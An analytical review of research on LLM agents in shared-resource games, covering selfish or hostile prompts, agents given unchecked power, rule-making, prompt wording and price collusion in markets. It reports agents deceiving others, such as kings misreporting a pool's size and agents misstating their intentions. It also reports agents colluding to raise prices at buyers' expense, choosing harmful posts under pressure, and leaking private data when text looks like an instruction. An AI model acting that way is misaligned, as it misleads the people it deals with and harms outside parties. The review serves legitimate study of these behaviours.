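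The fall in gain probably overstates the damage. A group must harvest at least 95 of the first 100 units, or 19 per agent, to ruin a resource. Every run in the pasture and the river collapsed, yet the recorded gains there average about 12. These figures seem to leave out the three months before the newcomer arrived, which would mean that nine months of harvests are being compared with twelve.

The river's averages and spreads are also consistent with two of the five river failures having nothing to do with the newcomer. In those two runs, the established agents would have ruined the river before the newcomer came. In the other three, the newcomer would have found a clean river and the group would have used it up within the month, with the newcomer taking about 77 of the 100 units. This account is inferred from summary statistics, and the run-level data could confirm or refute it.

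The fall in equality is better evidence of harm, since it appears in all three scenarios. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the newcomer's effect, because the established villagers in those runs were also told to care about their village and its people, while the baseline agents were not. This instruction may have made the villagers more protective of the lake, or easier to exploit.

### Talking the newcomer round

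A published conversation from the lake shows how a group can respond after the newcomer, called Luke, catches 40 of the group's 80 tons in a month. An agent called John points out how little is left, names Luke's catch and asks Luke to consider a different approach. Luke concedes that it had been aggressive and offers to discuss a plan that would suit both the community and its own business. In a run that Piatti and colleagues plot as a successful example, the newcomer also takes a large catch when it arrives in month 4 and smaller ones afterwards.

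After such a month, the remaining 20 tons double to 40, so the threshold is now 20 tons, or 4 per agent, and the group must catch even less for the lake to refill. Most of the reduction falls on the villagers, who are four of the five agents who must cut back, even though Luke's catch caused the shortfall.

It's hard to say why the newcomer cut its catch. John's message may have persuaded it. But restraint also helps an agent that wants to make money for more than a month or two, so the newcomer could still have been following its instruction. Or the model's ordinary agreeableness may have led it to abandon the role once somebody complained politely. An instruction to empty the lake, with no mention of profit, would have distinguished the profit explanation from the other two.

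The villagers could punish Luke only with words, and agents in this game rarely use words that way. In ordinary games, GPT-4-turbo classified about 1% of the messages from four of the stronger models as excuses or punishment. Talk still helped GPT-4o. Without it, the model's mean survival fell from 6.6 months to 4.0 in the pasture and from 9.2 to 2.4 in the river, though all five lake runs still survived.

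### Groups that overuse a resource unaided

Seven of GPT-4o's fifteen groups collapsed even without a selfish newcomer, and most of the other models did much worse. Part of the problem was arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a harvest on its own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. They then added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. With that sentence, all 15 of GPT-4o's groups survived, seven more than before, whereas adding the selfish newcomer had reduced the number of surviving groups by at most three.

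Newer models also overuse resources when their agents have ordinary goals. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a game with four agents that produce and use electricity. Each agent has a surplus by day and a shortage at night. It can store energy privately, add some to a shared reserve, draw on that reserve, or cut its own demand. The agents cannot talk or see what the others put in and take out. In each run, all four agents use the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

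The reserve regrows fastest at an intermediate level, so a group that drains it below that level slows its recovery. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed the regrowth rate while holding demand fixed. All three model families kept the reserve at or above its most productive level, on average, when demand did not exceed peak regrowth. When demand was 10% or 20% above the peak, all three drained it below that level. In the 20% condition, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. The reserve dropped below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the same agents then had less electricity in later rounds.

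Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity running, a self-interested goal that any owner would set and that doesn't direct the agent to take from the others. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested optimisers would preserve the reserve if each valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. The models' behavior looked more like that of optimisers that put much less weight on the future.

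Poor planning, as well as greed, can threaten a shared resource. A well-meaning agent that can't plan may destroy it, while an agent that wants everything for itself but plans well has reason to preserve it.

An adversary can do less additional damage when the group would have ruined the resource anyway. Under scarcity in the energy game, an adversary might only bring the decline forward by a few rounds, though that study included no adversary. The potential damage is greatest where the group would otherwise succeed. The GPT-4o lake runs are the clearest example, and the newcomer's measurable effect in those runs was on who got the fish.

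### An agent entitled to whatever is left

The newcomer had the same rights as everyone else, so the others could see its catch and adjust their own in response. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* removes that equality. It adapts a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with human players. Four agents share a pool worth \$120. The pool doubles each round, up to that limit, and collapses if less than \$12 remains. A run lasts at most 12 rounds, and the agents cannot talk.

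In the equal version, all four agents choose at once, and each may take up to \$30. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the other three took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything left. In the final version, the king first tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. The prompts do not tell any agent to be greedy.

An agent's payoff in a round is

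$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R}{4}$$

where $z_i$ is what it takes and $R$ is what remains in the pool after everyone has taken their share. Suppose the three others leave \$84. If the king takes nothing, the remaining pool pays each agent \$21. If it takes everything, it gets \$28 and the others lose \$21 each. The king gains \$7 at a cost to them of \$63, and nothing is left for the next round. Seizing the whole pool therefore makes sense for a self-interested king only in the final round.

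Most kings took far too much well before then. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds, calculated from the published survival rates.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
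| Seven other models | 32 of 35 | 16 of 35 | 2 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| All eleven | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

These drops are much larger than the newcomer's, and chance does not plausibly explain the main one. In an analysis of six of the models, groups with a king lasted about 7 rounds fewer than groups of equals. The cap on the leader's harvest made a large difference. Groups with a boss lasted 8.2 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 for groups with a king, and the boss's group lasted longer in 22 of 30 matched runs.

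Letting the king misreport the pool affected survival less than the table suggests. Among the same six models, it shortened the average run by a further 0.7 rounds, which could easily be chance. But the king's average share of the remaining pool rose from 56% to 65%, and payoffs became less equal. Kings made a false announcement in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating the pool so that the others would take less. Their prompt had pointed out that the figure did not need to match the truth, which invited deception but did not require it.

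The labels do not seem to have caused these outcomes. When the king was renamed "Agent D" and the peasants also lost their title, GPT-4o-mini's groups still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o's still survived in all five.

GPT-4o's kings showed restraint until the last round, taking about \$15 a round through round 11 and about \$75 in round 12, when they wrote that the pool no longer had a future to protect. In the first round, they took \$17.40 on average, close to the \$18.16 that human kings took in the original experiment, while GPT-4o-mini's kings took \$72.60. The human comparison slightly overstates the models' restraint, because people played a single round and had no later harvest to protect, while the models had eleven more rounds to consider.

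Peasants sometimes contributed to the collapse as well as kings. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports a strong correlation across models between a leader's share and early collapse ($r = -0.86$), but part of that is automatic, because a leader that takes more leaves less to regrow. GPT-5's peasants exceeded their fair share in 64% of their decisions, and o4-mini's did so in all of them. Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants also exceeded theirs every time, yet every run survived because the king, who acted last, held back enough to make up for it.

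The two experiments can't establish that power is more dangerous than a selfish instruction, because they use different models and payoffs, and only the lake experiment allows discussion. GPT-4o is the only model in both. With neutral instructions, its kings did not cause any run to fail unless they could also misreport the pool. The obvious next test is to give a king the newcomer's prompt, which might be a hard test for GPT-4o.

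### Laws, fines and exile

A group that can change its own rules might contain a selfish member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of the fishery pass laws. After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. The software runs the proposed law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority stays in force. It can cap catches, fine an agent, move resources between accounts or exile a member.

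Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good when its catch and savings can't cover that. The lake's capacity stays at 100 in the easiest of three versions and shrinks to 65 or 56 in the others. At 56, the sustainable catch is 28, which feeds four agents. Rehm ran eight models five times each in every version, and counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds with no agent starving. Exile did not count as starvation.

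With a full lake, 30 of 40 runs succeeded when agents could make laws, compared with 21 of 40 when they could not. The difference is suggestive ($p = 0.035$) but not significant after correction for the six tests in the set ($p = 0.21$). When the lake shrank to 65, two of 40 runs succeeded in each condition. When it shrank to 56, one run succeeded with laws and none without.

The agents proposed laws that might have saved them, but most of these failed. Across the three versions, they made 2,171 proposals. Catch limits made up 47% of these, and 35% of the limits passed. Laws whose preview named a member for exile made up 17%, and fewer than 2% of those passed. The voters were partly protecting themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for exile bills it had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named the author.

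No agent in these games had an adversarial instruction, and the exiled members had usually done nothing wrong and only needed food. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that a group would tolerate an agent that takes 40 tons. One result hints that it might not. Rehm held separate votes on the same exile law, each with a different note attached. One note said that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law met none of these conditions, and the note cut support for removing another agent by 28 points. A group could meet all three conditions against an overfisher, because its catches are on the public record, but whether agents would then vote for exile is untested.

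The law-making power could also help an adversary. In another set of votes, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed only the timing of its exile clause. Only 8% of votes favored the law when the clause applied at once and the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the clause applied in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not misread the law. A hostile agent could plausibly exploit this by drafting a general-sounding conservation rule whose condition its target is bound to meet.

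A note telling agents to act in their own interest shifted these votes in the expected direction, raising approval for exiling someone else by 13 points and lowering approval for the voter's own exile by 14. These effects are small compared with the 47-point difference between the immediate and deferred versions, although that difference comes from a different law.

Rehm also let one agent enact laws without a vote in the harshest version of the lake. Success rose from one run in 40 to six, a difference that chance could just about explain. Unlike most of the kings, this dictator did no visible harm, perhaps because it had no special claim on the fish unless it wrote one into law. A shared treasury that started with 100 units worked better. With it, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members, since a group with savings had less reason to fight over who should leave. Binding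 contracts and outside mediators are other possible remedies, which are covered with the tests of defences.

### Populations of hundreds

The studies so far involve four or five agents, which can often work out who took too much. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 anonymous agents that cannot communicate. Calling a model for every move would cost too much at that scale, so the models write each strategy once in words and then translate it into code. The instruction asks for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with four synonyms for each so that the result doesn't depend on one word. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a total of 9,216 strategies for a common-pool game and two games about contributing to a shared benefit.

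In the common-pool game, an agent either takes a restrained share of the stock or twice that share, and sees only how many others showed restraint in the previous round. The published rules make it possible to work out what one selfish agent does if it always takes double and the others never respond. Let $c$ be the fraction of restrained agents. The stock then settles at

$$\frac{3c - 2}{c^2}$$

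of its full size, and it dwindles to nothing if $c$ is two thirds or less. One selfish agent in a group of four eventually pulls the stock down to 44%, and two destroy it.

Over the game's 20 rounds, the selfish agent in a group of four earns about 15% more than it would have by cooperating, while each of its partners loses 42%. In a group of 64, it earns about 97% more, and each partner loses about 1.5%. A single selfish agent therefore harms each partner less in a larger group, but every agent has a much stronger incentive to be selfish.

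Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an attitude for their assistants and tend to copy users who earn more. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish strategies and low total payoffs. An agent that always takes double earns twice as much as a restrained one in the same group, so restraint can spread only if groups with few selfish members do much better than the rest. This is probably harder in larger groups because the mix of strategies varies much less among random groups of 64 than among random groups of four.

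A selfish instruction changed some models' strategies more than others. The gap between collective and selfish strategies was smallest for Gemini in all three games, and for both Claude and Gemini it was markedly smaller in the common-pool game than in the other two. The common-pool gap may be smaller because a selfish player with 20 rounds ahead also has reason to preserve the stock, as the self-interested optimisers did in the energy game. Because the strategies are fixed code, agents in these populations cannot complain to an overfisher, as John did to Luke, or vote to exile one.

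## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

In the lake and harbour experiments, selfish or hostile prompts came with other changes, such as a newcomer who didn't know the group's history or a stricter rule for a valid deal. Other experiments keep the rules and payoffs fixed and change only a phrase or a few sentences of the prompt. These give a better idea of which words matter, though some change more than they seem to.

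### Selfish and collective goals

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied both an agent's goal and the name of its partner. Two agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each receives 10 points a round and contributes as many as it likes to a common pool, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. If an agent contributes $C$ and the two together contribute $T$, the agent earns

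$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

When a player contributes a point, it loses that point and both players receive 0.8 points. If both contribute everything, they earn 16 points each, compared with 10 if neither contributes. But each player earns more by keeping its own points, whatever the other does.

The neutral prompt gives only the rules. The collective prompt adds "Prioritize collective welfare", and the selfish prompt adds "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff". Long and Teplica also told each model that its partner was either another AI agent or a model with its own name. The second description was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3-235B. For each pair of models, they ran 100 games of each of the nine combinations of prompts, with and without the false name.

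They show the effect of the goals only in plots, but they tabulate the effect of the name. The table below shows how much an agent's contribution changed, in points out of 10, when the prompt named the partner as a copy of the agent. Each entry averages their figures over the partner's three possible prompts.

| Model | First version: collective | neutral | selfish | Second version: collective | neutral | selfish |
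|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first version, the name made three of the four models with a selfish goal contribute more. The selfish goal itself may explain this. If a copy always makes the same choice, each point an agent contributes returns 1.6 points to it instead of 0.8, so it gets the most points by contributing everything. The models occasionally mentioned that their partner could reason as they did. But a selfish goal doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed less with a supposed copy when their goal was collective welfare, which favours full contribution with any partner.

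In the second version, every average effect was smaller than one point, and the selfish models' extra generosity disappeared. Long and Teplica conclude that the effects carried over in a slightly weaker form, but this is hard to reconcile with their own table. Besides rewording the prompts, they also stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name every round and stopped asking for the agent's reasoning. Any of these changes could explain the difference. The repetition is a plausible cause because Claude Sonnet 4 had begun to comment on the reminders. In one game, it counted seven of them and took them as a growing emphasis on competition.

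In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played one another, with 50 games per condition. The name raised the contribution of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt by up to about 2.5 points a round, although it had lowered that contribution in the two-player games.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) isolates the effect of a partner label's wording more cleanly. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One version of the prompt gives the partner's similarity to the model as a percentage. Another gives the same information as a percentage of difference, so 80% similar becomes 20% different. The models cooperated less when the prompt gave the difference, which must be an effect of the wording.

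### One round or all of them

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, changed how far ahead agents were told to look. In one game, agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed capacity, and in the other, they chose how much to produce for a common market. When told to seek the highest profit "for THIS round only", the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When told to seek the highest total over all rounds, they changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on their opening moves.

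A third prompt asks for the same total but adds the "key insight" that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they keep their shares and pay less. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. At the selfish equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes 0.9. Over three successive trials of ten rounds, the agents moved towards the outcome with the highest joint profit.

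Yao and colleagues wanted a hint that was not "too heavy handed", but their prompt also tells the agent to aim for low bids, signal this by bidding low, match low bids and punish high ones. The trials therefore mainly show that Gemini Pro can follow a plan. The money the bidders save is also lost by the seller of the capacity, who collects 0.2 instead of 1.0. In market simulations, instructions to seek profit led agents to form similar cartels at customers' expense.

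The effect of a long horizon wore off near the end. In the production game, each agent earns 25 when both produce 5 units, the selfish equilibrium, and about 28 when both produce only 3.75. In a published example, one agent raised its output from 3.75 to 4.5 units in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round, when it had no future cooperation left to protect. GPT-4o's kings similarly took most of the pool in round 12.

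This evidence is weaker than that from the public goods study, which ran 100 games per cell. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of runs for most conditions or report any uncertainty intervals, and they say only that other models with long context windows behaved similarly. When the prompt left out the horizon, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and their behavior depended heavily on the model.

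### Friends and enemies

A prompt can also specify the relationships between agents. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adds such relationships to the lake game that Piatti and colleagues built. The prompt gives each pair of agents a score for attitude, trust or influence, where an attitude of 1 means kindness and affection and −1 means hostility and resentment. It also tells the agents to consider these relationships in all their decisions.

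Shen and colleagues combined survival, over-usage, catch and equality into one score with a maximum of 100. The table shows how much higher groups of three scored when all their relations were positive than when all were negative, with five runs in each condition.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
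| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero for all of these differences except Qwen's for attitude and influence. For GPT-4.1, a few sentences about hostility changed the outcome from a healthy lake to near-total failure, although no agent had a selfish goal or special rights.

Positive relations helped much less in groups that did well without them. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive relations as with none. Llama-3.3-70B improved in several arrangements, but the gain depended on which four pairs the prompt described. Positive influence raised its score by 41.0 points when the pairs formed a chain, but by only 0.3 when they formed a tree.

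In 11 of 12 comparisons, groups of three scored lower when their prompt described every relation as neutral than when it mentioned no relations. An experimenter who used the neutral prompt as the baseline would therefore underestimate the damage from hostility and overestimate the benefit of friendship.

The prompt tells agents to act on the relations, so the collapse seems to come from agents following instructions. The relations are also mutual and known to all the agents. Shen and colleagues did not test one agent that secretly resents the others, which would be closer to the hostile agent in the harbour game.

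### Moral stories and bare payoffs

A prompt can change an agent's behavior by adding a moral setting, without giving the agent a goal. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in a neutral version and in three business settings. In one setting, two companies decide each month whether to train their language models on data that violates users' privacy. If both respect privacy, they split the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both do, the public finds out, and they share only 60 new users that month. Assuming a normal month brings 100 new users, a company always gets more users by violating privacy, 25 more if its competitor respects privacy and 5 more if its competitor also violates it.

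The opponent followed a fixed script, either always cooperating or always defecting, and in some runs an agent that earned too little was eliminated. Backmann and colleagues repeated each condition with five random seeds. Cooperation averaged 17% across the nine models in the neutral games and 41% in the moral settings. It rose for every model, from 20% to 68% for GPT-4o but only from 1% to 15% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-235B. As GPT-4o cooperated more, its payoff fell from 80% to 32% of the available range.

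The moral settings, however, change more than the wording. Defecting in the neutral game harms only the other player, while violating privacy also harms the users. The agent's own payoff stays the same, but an agent that gives any weight to third parties now has a reason to cooperate. The prompt also describes one option in disapproving terms. An experiment could separate the effect of the disapproving wording from the effect of the added harm by describing the same harm to users in neutral language.

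Game-theoretic presentation, by contrast, makes models choose more selfishly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) starts with realistic stories that have the structure of well-known games, then adds numerical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, adding the numbers made 14 models choose the selfish equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average, and the option with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Tests that use bare payoffs may therefore make models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic task.

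According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari had already found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 responded strongly to whether the prompt described a casual friendship or a diplomatic relation, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded more to the game's structure. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with a business setting. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, so it adds little independent evidence.

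### A number already filled in

A default is a weaker kind of suggestion, since it gives the agent neither a goal nor a reason. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested defaults on seven models in two games. In the extraction game, each of four agents takes between 0 and 30 tokens. If the group takes $X$ tokens in total, an agent that takes $x$ earns

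$$x\,(2.3 - 0.025X)$$

At the selfish equilibrium, each agent takes about 18.4 tokens and earns 8.5. The group does best when each agent takes 11.5 and earns 13.2. If all four take 23, the tokens are worth nothing. In the contribution game, the four agents must give at least 60 tokens in total or lose whatever they gave.

The prompt shows a default number as already entered and adds one of four sentences. Montero-Porras and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model instead of repeating each prompt many times. They then measured how much the default raised the probability of that number. The table gives the average increase in percentage points.

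| What the sentence tells the agent | Extraction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, and the agent can change it | 53 | 41 |
| The value is pre-filled, and the agent may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| The value is shown by default, and the agent should select whatever it prefers | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests the value, and the agent should choose its preferred number | 70 | 32 |

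All four sentences leave the agent free to choose, and the first two mean almost the same thing. But when the default was 26, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% under the first sentence and 88% under the second. No sensible strategy leads to choosing 26, because the group would ruin the resource if everyone took that much. Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with a probability of 90% under the second and fourth sentences and 0% under the third.

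The models also responded differently in the two games. With the first sentence, the defaults added an average of 63 points for GPT-5.4 in the extraction game but only 4 in the contribution game. For Llama 3.3, they added 35 in the extraction game and 96 in the contribution game. Ranking these two models by their results in one game would therefore have given the wrong order for the other.

Someone who controls the form an agent fills in could use this to drain a shared resource without giving the agent an adversarial goal. The permissive third sentence offers only partial protection, and it weakens helpful defaults as well as harmful ones. However, each agent made a single decision, and the GPT models ran with their reasoning turned off. A model that worked through the payoffs first might be harder to influence.

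### Threats, targets and permission to lie

An agent's owner may tell it to win at all costs. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is the closest matched test of such pressure. It simulates a market in internet memes, where the people harmed are third parties. The agent chooses a meme to post and earns "karma" from readers' votes. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or false claims about a public figure. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B all faced the same 33 news events and made 1,089 decisions across all conditions.

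| What the prompt adds | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An aggressive demand to maximise karma | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| A target twice as high | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Aggressive language on top of elimination | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a detectable effect, and it changes more than the wording because it adds a new consequence for failure. The other intervals are too wide to rule out changes of several points. The averages also combine models that responded differently. The demand to maximise karma lowered the share of harmful choices from 27% to 15% for GPT-5.1 and raised it from 52% to 59% for Qwen3-32B, though with 33 events per model, each shift amounts to only a few decisions.

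The size of the elimination effect is also uncertain. In a separate test, Sakib and colleagues added the elements of pressure one after another. Adding elimination raised harmful choices by a further 20 points, but then telling the agents that they had been losing for several rounds lowered the average by 15 points.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested how 17 models negotiating for a user responded to pressure in the other side's messages. Urgent language raised the rate of breaches, such as disclosing a passport number, by 1 point, and appeals to authority did not raise it at all. Text written to look like an instruction raised it by 16 points. As in the meme results, language that merely sounded forceful had little effect. But these results do not show how a negotiating agent would respond to threats from its owner.

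Offering the agent a personal gain can backfire. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether people and models break an imperfect rule to reach a goal. People broke the rule in 10.9% of cases without a personal incentive and 20.1% with one. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in at most 4% of cases with a personal incentive.

Permission to deceive had a clearer effect. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated next actions with their actual ones in a sustainability game. The agents misreported their intentions 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. *Evolving Deception* (2026), however, found that permission made bidding agents deceive more in single-turn contests without improving their win rates.

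### How the kinds of wording compare

These studies use different scales, so their effects cannot be ranked by size and are better compared by how consistent their direction is. A moral setting raised cooperation in all nine models, and positive relations did better than negative ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. The partner's name had opposite effects in different models and in different versions of the same game.

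The formula for goals in the harbour game suggests one reason. A selfish goal raises the weight an agent gives its own payoff, and a hostile relation lowers the weight it gives someone else's. A moral setting introduces another party whose interests might count. An instruction to consider only this round sets the weight on every later round to zero, so it is a goal expressed in terms of time. Threats and urgent language add no information about whose payoffs should count or when, and neither does a demand for karma where karma already measures success.

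Rehm's note telling voters at the lake to act in their own interest fits this pattern, as it shifted their votes in the expected direction. Defaults are an exception, because they changed some models' behavior almost completely without changing any of the weights. A prompt can apparently change an agent's behavior either by telling it what to value or by presenting it with an answer, and the second method seems to depend much more on the exact wording.

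### Obedience, imitation or incentives

A model prompted to be selfish may contribute little to a common pool for any of three reasons. It may interpret "selfish" as an instruction to keep its points. It may recognise a public goods game and imitate the free riding described in textbooks. Or it may have worked out from the payoffs that keeping the points earns more. In the standard game, all three explanations predict the same low contribution.

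Researchers have changed prompts in several ways to test whether a model is imitating its training data or obeying instructions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and never names the game, which makes imitation harder, though a model might still recognise the pattern of payoffs. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the chance that a match will end, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varies the size of the stakes. To test for obedience, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) first gives a trading agent only its role, then adds a goal and a motive for concealment. If the agent deceives when given only its role, it is not following an instruction to deceive, but it could still be imitating its training data.

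The existing results do not all favour the same explanation. The Gemini Pro agents defected in the last round, which was the best move given the payoffs but is also a textbook result. The same agents played erratically when they could see only the total of the others' moves, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. In the meme market, raising the stated chance of removal for a harmful post from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices, even though such posts already had a poor expected payoff. Lowering it to 20%, however, raised harmful choices by 8 to 17 points among agents under pressure. These agents may respond to incentives only in some circumstances, or the effects may be too noisy to interpret.

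A better test would change the payoffs so that a selfish agent should take the opposite action. In the two-player public goods game, raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.2 would do this, because each contributed point would then return 1.1 points to the contributor. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should then contribute everything. Combining each multiplier with a familiar or a disguised description of the game gives the following predictions for an agent with a selfish prompt.

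| Explanation | Familiar, 1.6 | Familiar, 2.2 | Disguised, 1.6 | Disguised, 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the word "selfish" | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Imitates the familiar game | Low | Low | Unclear | Unclear |
| Responds to the payoffs | Low | Full | Low | Full |

Obedience and imitation can still produce the same behavior in the familiar game, so the experiment would also need a neutral prompt. Under that prompt, an agent that merely obeys would have no instruction to keep its points, but one that imitates the familiar game should still free-ride. Each condition would need several paraphrases as well, because replacing one sentence about a default with a nearly identical one moved GPT-5.4 from mostly ignoring the default to mostly following it.

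## Market simulations in which outsiders bear the cost

Agents that cooperate well with each other can still harm people outside the deal. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 4 per unit to make. At a price of 6, they sell 100 units in total and earn a combined profit of 200. If both charge 9, total sales fall to 80 units, but the profit per unit rises from 2 to 5, so they earn 400.

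Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. They pay 3 extra on each of the 80 units they still buy, or 240, and they lose the benefit of the 20 units they no longer buy. If demand is linear between the two prices, those 20 units were worth 7.50 each on average to buyers who had paid 6, which adds 30 to the loss. Buyers then lose 270 in total, while the sellers gain 200.

This would count as a success under the measures used in the negotiation and lake games, because they don't include the buyers. The sellers' average result doubles, and their results are as equal as before.

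Each seller still has a reason to undercut the other. At a price of 9, each sells 40 units and earns 200 a round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly the whole market and earns close to 400. If its rival then returns to 6 permanently, both earn 100 a round, which is 100 less than before, so two rounds cancel the gain. Sellers that expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without communicating.

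An owner can produce such prices by telling its agent to fix them. Yao and colleagues came close to this when they told bidders to keep their bids low and punish high ones. An owner can also ask only for profit and leave the agent to discover that high prices are profitable. An agent can also take an advantage after learning that it is unfair to others. A ban on prompts that call for price-fixing would stop only agents told to fix prices.

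### Sellers that cannot talk

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) has two GPT-4 agents set the prices of two competing products for 300 periods. Each agent receives both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and writes notes for its next turn. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is a program, and the agents cannot send messages. Each agent is instructed to maximize long-run profit.

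Fish and colleagues compared two wordings over 21 runs each. One warned against "actions which undermine profitability", and the other noted that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. With both, prices ended above the competitive level, which is this market's selfish equilibrium. The warning led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the warning also answered that undercutting sells more, so the other wording seems to have changed the emphasis rather than added information. The researchers later found that their results held for GPT-5.2.

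Their main results are prices and profits, but the published demand formula makes it possible to work out what buyers would lose. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. In the version with a unit cost of 1, if both sellers charge $p$, the standard formula for this kind of demand gives

$$100 \times 0.25 \times \ln\left(1 + 2e^{(2-p)/0.25}\right)$$

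| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold | 94 | 73 |
| Joint profit | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |

At the monopoly price, buyers lose more than half their surplus, about 1.7 units for every unit the sellers gain. Some agents charged more than the monopoly price, which costs buyers still more but earns the sellers less than a perfect cartel would make.

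However, a profit goal does not always hurt buyers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets all the sales. Two agents could sustain high prices when each used a model that read the raw history, including its rival's prices, and set one price each period. In another deployment, the model read a summary of its own profits every 25 periods and assigned probabilities to the possible prices, and software used these to draw a price at random. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

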